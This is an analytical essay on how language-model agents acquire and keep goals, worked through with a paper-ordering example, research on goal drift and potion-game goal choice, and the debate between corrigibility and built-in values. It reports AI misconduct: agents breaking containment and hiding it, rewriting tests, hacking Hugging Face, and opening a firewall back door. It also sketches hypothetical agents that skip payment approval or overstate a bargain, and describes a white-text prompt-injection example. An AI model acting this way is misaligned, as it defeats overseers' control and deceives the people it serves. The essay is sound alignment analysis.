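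Long tasks require very reliable recovery from obstacles. Suppose a project meets 100 unexpected obstacles, and failing to get back on course after any one of them ends the project. A system that recovers 95 per cent of the time finishes fewer than one project in a hundred. At 99 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of them, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent. A system that took up a new aim whenever it met an obstacle would almost never finish. With a tool AI, a person has to get the project back on course each time. With bounded services the planner does this, and with Scientist AI the scaffold does, so every arrangement needs some part that can return to the target.

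Soares adds that the target may not be the one people trained or asked the system to pursue. Humans evolved under selection for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, company and admiration, and later invented birth control. A very capable system with the wrong target would be good at dealing with obstacles of every kind, including people who tried to switch it off.

The connection between long tasks and wanting is hard to dispute, partly because it is close to a definition, and Soares himself says it feels almost tautological. The conclusion about switching the system off also assumes that a system able to overcome obstacles will work around the people in charge. A good builder works around late deliveries, bad weather and a cracked foundation, yet stops when the owner cancels the job. A persistent AI system could make the same distinction if training taught it to, but recent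 experience isn't encouraging. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

### Where the persistence comes from

One reply to Soares is that an agent's persistence can come from its scaffold or its task. A critic who answered him online expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds, meaning software that prompts a model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and repeat. For example, an agent might have to move a company's records to a new database. The scaffold puts the request into every input, checks for missing records and feeds each failure back to the model. The agent may return to its target a hundred times simply because the request is still there, and it stops when someone deletes the request.

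Soares's definition is about behaviour, so it counts this whole system as wanting to move the records, wherever the persistence comes from. But the source matters a great deal for controlling the system, because an operator can read and rewrite a request but not a tendency spread across billions of weights. Still, an agent that breaks out of its containment to finish a task does damage even if it would have dropped the task as soon as someone withdrew it.

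Another reply is that a system can act well by imitating people, without any final goal of its own. A model trained only to predict text might write the next command because a competent engineer would probably write it. Its actions would work toward a result because the engineer's did, and it might also copy the engineer's habit of stopping when the manager says so. Bengio objects that people wrote the training text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that reproduces their patterns also reproduces those goals, including the wish to stay alive and control their circumstances. The reply also applies to fewer and fewer of the systems companies build, because developers now reward agents for completing tasks, which favours whatever works over what an engineer would have done.

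The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of how "tool-like" a system is. Soares's critic tried to turn it into a forecast. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI system could write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If so, he was 85 per cent confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A defender of Soares replied that the meaning of "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement, and that defining it would take real scientific progress. The critic then asked what Soares had observed when he judged that existing models didn't want much, and suggested polling researchers if nothing better was available. The question was fair, because if people can recognise wanting in a model's behaviour, they should be able to say roughly what would count as more of it.

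### Lasting goals and limited ones

Even if Soares is right that difficult work needs a system that keeps returning to its target, the target can be limited. An agent that moves a database has to keep that goal for perhaps three months, through every failed check, but doesn't need it afterwards. The AI that Shah has in mind also holds its goals in this limited way, dropping a project when its user does. People would give it goals in plain language, and it would have enough common sense not to resist when they changed their minds. Shah thinks this may be easier than teaching an AI system human values, since it mostly requires learning social norms, which nearly everyone picks up.

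This system could also be described as maximising a single goal, such as following orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge crazy. Shah resists that description because it raises the old worry that a small mistake in the goal would be disastrous. He hopes that common sense could instead be part of how the system reasons, but doesn't claim to know how to build such a system.

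Some valuable work, such as running a company, has no natural end. A board that tells an agent to increase profits, with no deadline or limits, has given it an explicit, open-ended goal. The board could instead set a new goal each quarter, as the person in Shah's example does each morning. This would slow the work somewhat and take some of the directors' time, but the agent could still do most of the same work.

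## Where the goals of a language-model agent come from

A board that gives an agent a new goal each quarter controls the wording of that goal. How much the board controls the agent depends on how the words reach the neural network and what else influences the network at the same time. Most of these factors are involved even when an agent makes a small purchase.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a school's office manager asks an agent to compare suppliers of printer paper and order 50 reams for less than $500, to arrive by Friday. The company that provides the agent has already written a system prompt for all its customers, which says the agent must ask before it pays for anything. The scaffold gives the model the manager's request, the system prompt and a list of available commands.

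The model begins by planning to find three suppliers, work out each one's total price, check the delivery dates, and order from the cheapest one that qualifies. *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) describes planning as two activities, breaking a task into subgoals like these and having the agent criticize and correct its own earlier steps. The manager wrote none of these subgoals, but the scaffold feeds them back to the model along with the request. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd points out that only "some sort of tag or status" separates what the user asked for from the subgoals the agent has added.

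The model then writes a search command, the scaffold runs it, and three suppliers' pages enter the input. Only Supplier A qualifies, charging $8.40 a ream and $45 for delivery, or $465 in all. Supplier B charges $7.90 a ream, but delivery by Friday costs $110, which brings the total to $505. Supplier C charges $9 a ream with free delivery, or $450 in all, but the paper would arrive on Monday.

A model's input is limited in length, so the agent saves a short note of this result in an external store and drops the pages from its input. Weng calls the input the agent's short-term memory and the external store its long-term memory. Later steps depend on what the note contains. If it lists the three totals but not the delivery dates, the agent may switch to supplier C to save $15.

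After the manager approves the purchase, the agent pays and checks whether it has finished. A few lines of ordinary code could check that an order number exists and that the total is below $500, but they would also accept 50 reams of the wrong size. The scaffold can instead prompt the model to check whether it has met the request, which catches more kinds of mistake but relies on the model to judge its own work.

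| Part of the task | Where the goal is | Who can read it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | System prompt | The developer, and often not the user | A new version from the developer |
| Request | Conversation | The user, and the developer if it keeps logs | A new message from the user |
| Subgoals | The model's own text, which the scaffold feeds back to it | Anyone with access to the log | The model, after any new result |
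| Tool calls | Commands and the pages they return | Anyone with the log; each supplier sees its own part | Whoever writes the pages |
| Notes | A file or database | The user, if the product displays it | The model, or anyone who can edit the file |
| Completion check | Scaffold code, or the model's judgement | People can read the code, but only the model's account of its judgement | New code, or new training |

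Everything in the table except the model's judgement is text or code, but the text doesn't fully determine what the agent should do. If an 8 per cent sales tax applies to supplier A's whole bill, the order costs $502.20. That breaks the manager's $500 limit only if the limit includes tax, which the request doesn't specify. The agent might ask. If it doesn't, its answer comes from tendencies that training has put into the weights.

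### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

People once found it hard to see how a program that outputs text could come to pursue anything. The question *How would a language model become goal directed* drew long theoretical answers on an online forum. In 2026 the person who had asked it returned to say that the answer now seemed "blindingly obvious". Two programs from the spring of 2023 contributed a lot to this change.

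Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor, shared the forerunner of BabyAGI on 28 March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he had been trying to build a company run entirely by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The shortened version he released was 140 lines long. The user typed an objective and a first task into the script. The program sent the first task on its list to the model, stored the answer, asked the model what further tasks the objective now required, and had it rank the list by priority. It then repeated these steps with the next task. The original version didn't carry out what the model wrote, so it couldn't, for example, place an order for paper.

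AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released two days later, could run commands. According to Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT*, its system prompt had six parts, beginning with the agent's description and goals. A version from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, put the user's request in a numbered list under the heading "GOALS" and told the model to use a "finish" command once it had completed its tasks. The program assessed its progress on each cycle, as the survey *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes.

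Neither program changed the model's weights. Someone could replace a line about printer paper with one about the weather in San Francisco, and the same model would start on a weather report. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) found that an agent of this type, adapted only by rewriting its prompt, outperformed models trained to imitate examples of the test tasks.

It was therefore natural to think the goal was in the text. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for the safety of these agents on the grounds that their goals are written in natural language people can read. Even in 2023, though, the text was not enough on its own. GPT-4 was likely to treat a list of goals as instructions because it had been through post-training, whereas a base model might have added a second goal to the list.

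### When training rewards long tasks

AutoGPT's prompt had to tell the model to keep criticising its own behaviour, and the agent often repeated steps it had already finished. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 learned in training to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one failed. In *System 2 Alignment*, Herd distinguishes scripted reasoning from reasoning learned in training, and expects developers to prefer training because it has produced the best results so far.

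A little notation makes it easier to see what this does to the claim that the goal is in the text. Write the probability that the agent takes action *a* as

*P*(*a* | *g*, *s*; θ),

where *g* is the stated goal, *s* is everything else in the input, and θ stands for the weights. Editing the request changes *g* for one task. Training changes θ, and with it the response to every possible *g*. The claim that the goal is in the text then means that, for almost any *s*, the agent's actions depend on *g* in the way a reasonable reader of *g* would expect. That can be true, but only if θ makes it true.

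Training on long tasks probably makes it truer in one respect. The tasks have thousands of different goals, but they all reward working out what the prompt asks for and persisting until it is done. Herd expects this to produce a model that sticks to a goal over the medium term, whatever the goal is. The training instills a readiness to pursue whatever the text requests, not a wish for printer paper in particular, so the model should follow the manager's request through more setbacks than AutoGPT would have.

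The same training also rewards anything else that helped the model pass. Suppose the practice tasks included online shopping, and the automatic check counted every completed order as a success. The model might then develop a tendency to complete orders, and the manager would see no sign of it until every supplier charged more than $500. The agent would still shop for what the text asked for, but its weights would determine which part of the request it dropped when it couldn't satisfy every part.

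Developers can also train a written goal into the weights. *What goals will AIs have*, a list of hypotheses about future systems, counts both the instructions an AI receives directly and the guidelines its developers use in training as written specifications. OpenAI used such guidelines in deliberative alignment, a training method it announced in December 2024. As *System 2 Alignment* explains, a second model scored answers by how well they followed a written policy on which requests to refuse, and reinforcement learning strengthened the reasoning behind the high-scoring answers. People can still read that policy, but deleting it would not change a model already trained on it, whereas deleting a line from AutoGPT's prompt took effect at once.

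### Seven sources of goals

In 2025 Herd listed seven places a language-model agent can get its goals: pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's prompt, the user's prompt, prompt injection, the agent's own reasoning, and learning during use. A practical way to group them is by how a goal can be removed. Someone can remove a stated goal by deleting text, but has to train the model further to remove a trained disposition.

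The developer's rule about asking before payment and the manager's request for paper are both stated goals. So is a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider plants in material the agent will read. Supplier B, for example, could add a line in white text on a white background telling purchasing agents that their customer prefers express delivery and has approved the cost. Anyone who looks for this line can read it as easily as the manager's request, but nobody responsible for the agent wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) warns that as agents get access to more tools and outside data, the openings for attack extend well beyond any single user prompt. The rule, the request and the injection all reach the model through the same input. The scaffold can label where each came from, but the model's ability to give those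 labels the right weight is itself a trained disposition.

A language model picks up dispositions from the people and characters in its training text. According to Anthropic, it learns during pre-training to simulate many different ones, real and fictional, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. An agent buying paper, for example, may haggle with a supplier or favour a well-known brand because buyers in its training text did so.

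Fine-tuning, the part of post-training that adjusts an existing model with further examples or rewards, adds objectives that have little to do with predicting text. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave* gives the example of feedback that steers a model away from hate speech. Herd distinguishes training for correct answers from training for answers that people like, and expects them to produce different goals with different levels of risk. In the ordering task, a model trained to pass automatic checks might split supplier B's $505 bill into two orders of $252.50, each under the limit. A model trained to please human judges might buy from A and describe the purchase as a better bargain than it was.

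The agent's own reasoning can draw on all of these sources to produce new goals. Suppose the manager is slow to reply and Friday is close. The agent may reason that asking about payment would delay the order, and adopt the subgoal of getting the paper without asking. Nobody stated that subgoal, and training may never have rewarded it in this form. Herd describes this as "stirring the pot" of the other sources. If the agent writes down its reasoning, people may be able to catch the new goal, but a commenter on the list objected that much of a model's reasoning never appears in its written steps.

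Learning during use can change how an agent interprets a goal even if its wording stays the same. After an earlier order, the agent may have saved a note that the manager accepted a bill of $512 without complaint. It might then read "less than $500" as "about $500". Someone who finds the note can delete it. If the agent learned by updating its weights instead, the change would be a trained disposition and much harder to find.

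It is difficult to trace a real incident to one source. In December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's own firewall. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the case to introduce "implicit agency", the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. The connection could have come from a habit learned in training, a subgoal the agent reached by reasoning, or an instruction in something it read, and each would need a different fix.

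Herd thinks that language models have so far mostly done what their prompts ask, and he hopes that the developer's goals can stay dominant, but he worries about agents that think for longer. An agent that finishes a subgoal has to work out what the subgoal was for, which leads it back to the user's request. A more capable agent might then reason about why it follows requests at all. A commenter replied that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it, since people can question why they get thirsty and still get thirsty. The commenter added that developers have used enormous amounts of computation to make models follow instructions. Herd answered that hunger strikers override a basic drive to serve a goal they reached by thinking. Both analogies rely on humans, whose drives have a different origin from a model's, and as of September 2025 Herd had found no experiment that tested the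 question directly.

### What models choose when nobody states a goal

Trained dispositions are easier to study when the prompt leaves the choice of goal open. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a game that 175 people had already played. On each turn, the player, an apprentice alchemist, chooses which of six potions to attempt and then adds two or four ingredients in order. If the order is right, the flask fills. The recipes never change, but the player has to discover them.

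The game has 12 practice turns in which the program assigns the potions, then 144 turns of free choice, then an unannounced test on all the recipes. The researchers ran each of five models through a text version 50 times, adding the results of earlier turns to the prompt so that the model could learn from them. Other researchers had trained one of the five, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people.

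| Average | Chose the same potion as on the turn before | Correct recipe during free choice | Correct recipe in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

People tended to work through the potions and then practise the recipes they had found. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it over and over. Its median test score was 17 per cent, the score of a player who knows one recipe in six. In every run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chose the potion at the top of the list, and it usually kept trying to make that potion without finding the recipe.

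Molinaro and colleagues measured the variety of choices by their entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of turns a player spent on potion *i*. The maximum for six potions is ln 6, or 1.79. People averaged 1.67, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 5.3 potions (*e*^1.67). GPT-5 averaged 0.12, equivalent to about 1.1 potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, at 1.51, or about 4.5 potions.

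Changes to the set-up made little difference to what GPT-5 chose. Step-by-step reasoning raised its score during free choice to 99 per cent and its test score to 32 per cent, but the model repeated the previous potion even more often. Telling it to behave like a student in a psychology study had almost no effect. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the original game in a web browser and also kept repeating its choices, even when they failed. In a different game, players filled nets with one kind of sea creature and could switch to another when better offers appeared. People held on to their first choice for too long, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs.

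Molinaro and colleagues see the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a sign of reward hacking, which means exploiting an easy way to get positive feedback. That may be too harsh, because the prompt described a game about making potions and didn't ask the player to learn every recipe, so filling the flask as often as possible was a fair reading of it. But most people explored even though they didn't know about the test either and earned nothing extra for learning the recipes.

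The models received the same descriptions of the game and settled on different goals, so the differences must come largely from their training. A purchasing agent has similar freedom to choose a goal if the manager only asks it to "sort out our paper supply". An agent that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the potion game would take whichever supplier came first in the search results, and one that behaved like GPT-5 would keep reordering from the first supplier that delivered. No one has tested whether models carry these habits over from a game to real purchases, and newer models may not share them. A manager can reduce the influence of such habits by stating the price limit, the deadline and how many suppliers to compare.

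## The case for aligning the stated goal

A manager who adds a delivery date or a price limit changes what an agent does without changing the network inside it. Seth Herd thinks this should affect what alignment researchers work on. Many of them try to improve the language model, hoping that a well-behaved model will make a well-behaved agent. Herd thinks this hope is reasonable, but is surprised that so little work deals with the agent as a whole. An agent writes its own subgoals, keeps notes and may learn as it works, so it can go wrong in ways that never show up in a single reply. In the paper order, for example, an agent whose model answered every question correctly could still miss the Friday deadline because an earlier note left out the date.

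### The argument in steps

Herd set out this view in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), a hurried list of ten predictions that he posted soon after AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared. The list isn't a formal argument, but together with his later comments it comes to roughly this:

1. The first AI systems that are dangerous in their own right will probably be language-model agents.
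2. What such an agent does depends on the goal in its input as well as on its network, so two agents with the same network can do opposite things.
3. The agent takes its goal in ordinary language and reasons about it in ordinary language.
4. The network understands language well enough to read the goal roughly as its writer meant it, and training has made the network act on that reading.
5. People can read, test and rewrite a sentence far more easily than a set of weights.
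6. Alignment work should therefore address the agent and its stated goal, and not only the network.

An early agent called ChaosGPT, which was AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity, showed how much the goal matters. Herd found it frightening to read its plans as it made them, although it was too stupid to get very far. The readable plans would have helped anyone trying to stop it, but they didn't make its goal good.

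The conclusion is only that researchers should look at the agent as well as the network. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If the network misinterprets the goal, or interprets it correctly but does something else, then the plain-English goal is a misleading description of what the agent will do.

Herd conceded from the start that three problems remain. The outer alignment problem is choosing a goal that would have good results if an AI pursued it. One suggestion was to give agents the top-level goal of reducing suffering. Herd answered "No! No! No!", presumably because an agent could end all suffering by ending all life. The alignment stability problem is keeping the goal in place, since an agent can misinterpret it, lose it among subgoals or move away from it through further learning. The inner alignment problem is getting the network itself to pursue the intended goal. That problem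 would return if training produced a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs its own internal search for ways to achieve some other goal.

He also predicted an internet full of agents within a year. In a later note, written after o1 appeared, Herd said he was "not sure" whether agents had changed alignment. Progress had been slower than he expected. People rarely write down every step of their thinking, so models were poor at reasoning step by step until developers trained them to do it. Agents also had trouble with web pages until they could process them as images. Herd still thought that agents would probably be the first dangerous form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He now thought their biggest advantage was that developers already train language models to follow instructions as intended. The spread of agents in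 2026 suggests that he was right to expect them but expected them too soon.

### Letting the system learn first

In 2024 Herd described a broader approach called goals selected from learned knowledge. Reinforcement learning usually creates a goal and teaches it at the same time. Developers reward examples of good behaviour and hope that the examples together define the goal they had in mind. Herd proposed that developers instead let a system learn about the world first, by whatever method works, and then choose one of its learned concepts as its goal.

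Suppose developers want a household robot to keep children safe. Over a few thousand scored trials, "keep the children safe" and "keep the children indoors" might earn the same rewards, and the robot could learn either. A system that has already learned a lot about families has separate concepts for the two, and its developers only have to pick out the right one. Those concepts are also likely to be richer than any it would learn from rewards alone, because a system that learns by prediction can compare its guess with everything that happened next, while a reward is a single number.

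A commenter pointed out that human feedback may also work by selecting from concepts the model already has. Herd agreed and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name. With human feedback, nobody states which concept they are selecting, and the result could be something like "do what people like in these situations". Herd gives three examples of how developers might choose more deliberately.

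Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI that would learn as the brain does, proposed one of them in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). In such an AI, one part would produce thoughts, including plans, and another part, the value function, would score them. In a simple version of this model, the score of a thought is a weighted average of the scores of the concepts in it:

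*V*(thought) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of concept *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its share of the thought. Byrnes imagines someone who hears a person they idolise rave about the moon. The value of "moon" rises for the listener, and everything connected with it becomes more attractive, from moon posters to a career as an astronaut. If "moon" goes from 0 to 10 and makes up half the thought of buying a poster, the poster's score rises by 5.

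Developers would train an AI until it had the concept "human flourishing", then find the activity that goes with the concept, perhaps by recording the network while a person in a video says those words. Herd's *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) describes the remaining step, which is to directly set the connections from that activity to the part of the system that scores plans. "Human flourishing" would get a very high value and everything else might get zero, so the AI would favour plans to the extent that they involved human flourishing.

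The plan needs an AI that nobody has built, and tools that can distinguish the concept of human flourishing from the concept of someone in a video saying "human flourishing". The change must also be made after the AI understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. If everything else is set to zero, the AI might neglect to recharge its batteries, so Byrnes suggests letting useful steps regain some value of their own. But if flourishing has a value of 10 and acquiring electricity has a value of 2, a plan that is one-tenth about flourishing and otherwise neutral scores 1, while a plan that is only about electricity scores 2. Byrnes hopes that flourishing would stay far enough ahead to win when the AI reflected on what it cared about, but doesn't claim to know.

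Byrnes wrote at the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, that this type of plan has "severe issues" that may not be solvable. The main one is that an AI that keeps learning will meet new situations and revise its concepts, and the concept its developers chose may no longer have a clear meaning. For instance, the AI might have to decide whether people who had radically altered their bodies still counted as examples of human flourishing. Byrnes never meant the plan for today's language models, which he expects to level off before they reach AGI.

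In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". He assumes that a trained network contains a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any target, as a satellite navigator can find a route to any address. He also assumes that the network has a concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Developers would locate the search process and the concept, then rewire the network so that the search aimed at the concept. In terms of Karnofsky's formula for a tool AI, they would keep the arg max and replace *P*.

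If this worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the network's internal target themselves. Wentworth accepts that they would still have to choose the right target. He thinks the method is too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Developers would probably also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, since a half-formed search might already be directed at something else.

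Nobody can yet change a leading language model's goal by editing its internals. In the grid experiment, the edits that changed the agent's moves altered positions on its map, not its goal. A network may not even contain a separate search process. One critic of the proposal expects that most of the work lies in coming up with plans, even if a network then compares ten or a million of them. A new goal could then only select among the plans the network comes up with, just as a navigator that only knows about motorways will answer a request for the quietest route with the quietest motorway. Wentworth replies that a system without a general search may not be very dangerous, but that is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires one.

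Herd's remaining example, a goal stated in words, is the only one in everyday use. The words pick out concepts that the network learned in pre-training, so developers don't have to edit the network directly. But they have no reliable way to confirm that the words evoke the intended concept, or that this concept governs what the agent does. Herd would add checks to the scaffold, so that the agent or another model reviews each plan against the goal and catches occasional lapses. These checks help less if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the agent. Herd also said he was much more uneasy about agents that developers train by reinforcement learning to achieve goals over many steps, and developers have since begun training agents this way.

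### Do these agents make a catastrophe less likely?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language-model agents reduce the risk of people losing control of AGI by about a factor of ten. They start from an estimate by another philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, who assigned probabilities to a chain of claims. Each probability assumes that someone has built AGI and that the claims above it in the table are true.

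| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that may seek it | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
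| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the two right-hand columns as illustrations, not precise estimates. They exclude deliberate misuse, and therefore agents like ChaosGPT. They base their case for the reductions on three claimed gains.

Developers no longer have to turn a goal into a mathematical reward. Popov and colleagues tried to teach an AI to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Developers can give a language-model agent the instruction in English, and its model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. But rewards still shape the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could presumably interpret a request for a working program correctly, yet it sometimes rewrote the tests instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw that reinforcement learning might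 attract more investment if language-model agents performed worse. They suggested restricting it to narrow skills, but developers now also use it for long, general tasks.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect language-model agents to have fewer misgeneralised goals, which are goals that look right in training but prove wrong in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language-model agent is unlikely to make this mistake, because it can understand that a key is only useful for opening something. Yet Arghal and colleagues saw almost the same mistake in the grid experiment, where the agent sometimes fetched a key it didn't need. A larger model might do better, but the result shows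 that an agent can know what keys are for and still fail to act on that knowledge.

Language gives a clearer advantage where training leaves a goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues also trained an AI to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and it tended to choose the gem. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, whereas a person can tell a language-model agent which one to look for. But the person has to think of the distinction first, and the office manager who wrote "less than $500" probably wasn't thinking about sales tax.

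The third gain is that people can read an agent's beliefs, plans and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that the underlying network remains obscure, but we also understand people's reasons without understanding their neurons. A critic could object that an agent's written reasons may not be its real ones. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that hints in a prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which then justified their answers without mentioning the hints. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and report that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first part of that reply looks weak now that agents read web pages, which can include biased text written by people trying to sell something.

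Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether a future model, "GPT-10", might secretly use an agent to pursue goals of its own. They thought this would be hard, because the model wouldn't know that its output was controlling an agent, and any long-term plan would have to be stored in a memory file that people could read. But today's scaffolds tell the model which tools it has, and developers train it to use them, so it has plenty of evidence that it is running an agent. Their point about memory is stronger, at least for models whose weights stay fixed during use. They also suggest having an older model such as GPT-4 grade each plan for danger and block the bad ones. That would catch crude plans, but a much more capable model might produce plans whose dangers GPT-4 couldn't recognise.

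All three gains depend on the text controlling what the agent does, so they could fail together. Suppose, for example, that there is a 70 per cent chance that the text does control it, in which case the risk falls to 0.05 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't, in which case the risk stays at 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about 3 per cent, which is roughly a threefold reduction instead of a two-hundredfold one. A threefold reduction would still be a good reason to prefer agents with readable goals to agents without them.

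### Following instructions or pursuing good values

Even if an agent follows its written goal exactly, developers still have to choose a suitable one. They could tell the agent to follow people's instructions, or give it a goal such as human flourishing and let it work out what to do.

Herd favours giving an agent the goal of following instructions, mainly because people can then correct mistakes. An agent that pursues human flourishing would have the reason Bostrom described to resist changes to its goal. It would have that reason even if its idea of flourishing were badly wrong, because it would judge any change by that idea. An agent that does whatever its operators currently ask, like the one Shah describes, has no such reason. Researchers call openness to correction and shutdown "corrigibility". An instruction such as "do what I mean, and check with me" is also simpler to specify than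 a full account of human values, and it lets people change their minds about what they value.

Checking takes time, however, and the economic pressure to remove people from the process applies here too. An obedient agent would also serve a dictator or a fraudster as readily as anyone else, and Herd worries that humanity could solve alignment and still destroy itself through conflict or foolishness. Another critic accused him of assuming that AGI will share convenient properties of current language models, such as readily following instructions. Herd replied that it makes sense to prepare for the type of AGI he considers most likely. He also acknowledged that his comparison of the two goals does not address whether developers can instil either.

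Byrnes gives a technical reason to prefer a value like human flourishing, at least for the type of AI he studies. Developers could find that concept by showing the AI videos of people talking about it. To find the concept "I am being helpful and corrigible", they would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was sincere or acting for some other purpose. Good values would also give an AI a reason to refuse a harmful order, and guidance when no one had told it what to do. But if the values are slightly wrong, the AI may defend them. Byrnes accepts, for example, that an AI devoted to human flourishing might stop people from turning themselves into something more than human.

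Following instructions seems the better choice for the agents now in use, as long as there are limits on what anyone can instruct them to do. People can usually correct a mistaken instruction by giving a new one, but an agent with mistaken values may not accept new values. The case for relying on an agent's values becomes stronger as agents get more capable and their plans become harder for people to judge, although a mistake in those values would then do more damage.

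Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). An agent that followed the code would report that it couldn't place the order if the only way to get 50 reams by Friday were to skip the manager's approval.

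The code would also forbid models to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, linked the need for control to an incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) notes that the code does not require pure obedience, because it bans certain actions. The code also asserts that Microsoft's AI is not conscious. If that is right, it removes one objection to strict control, that such control might wrong the AI. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the question of consciousness as open.

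Microsoft asked for six weeks of public feedback, after which, Suleyman said, it would use the code to train its models. The results will depend heavily on how Microsoft scores failure in that training. BNN Bloomberg reports that a model should consider any violation of the code a failure. Suppose developers gave a reward of 1 for finishing a task within the rules and 0 for everything else. An agent that couldn't finish within the rules would get 0 for stopping honestly. If it finished by breaking a rule, and the automatic check caught nine violations in ten, it would average 0.1, so training would favour breaking the rule. To prevent this, developers would have to score a detected violation lower than an honest failure. If the check catches a share *d* of violations, the penalty must be larger than (1 − *d*)/*d*. That is about 0.11 when the check catches nine in ten, but when it catches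 half, the penalty must be larger than the reward for success.

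## Why behaviour can depart from the stated goal

The main objection to aligning the stated goal is that written instructions affect an agent's behaviour only as far as its network is disposed to follow them. This is why developers have to penalise agents that break written rules.

How serious the objection is depends on how often and why an agent's behaviour departs from its instructions. An agent's own history can come to influence its behaviour more than the instruction does, or the agent can reason its way to a new interpretation of the instruction. Training can also teach the network a written standard only partially.

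### Drift over long runs

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal as it works. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) had four models manage investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt set one of two goals, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and messages meant to draw it away from its goal without telling it to change that goal, such as an email from a pension fund that needed higher returns.

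The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent spent on the right stocks. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A few extra sentences, telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted the goal, since a human manager told only to maximise profit might still pay attention to complaints about pollution.

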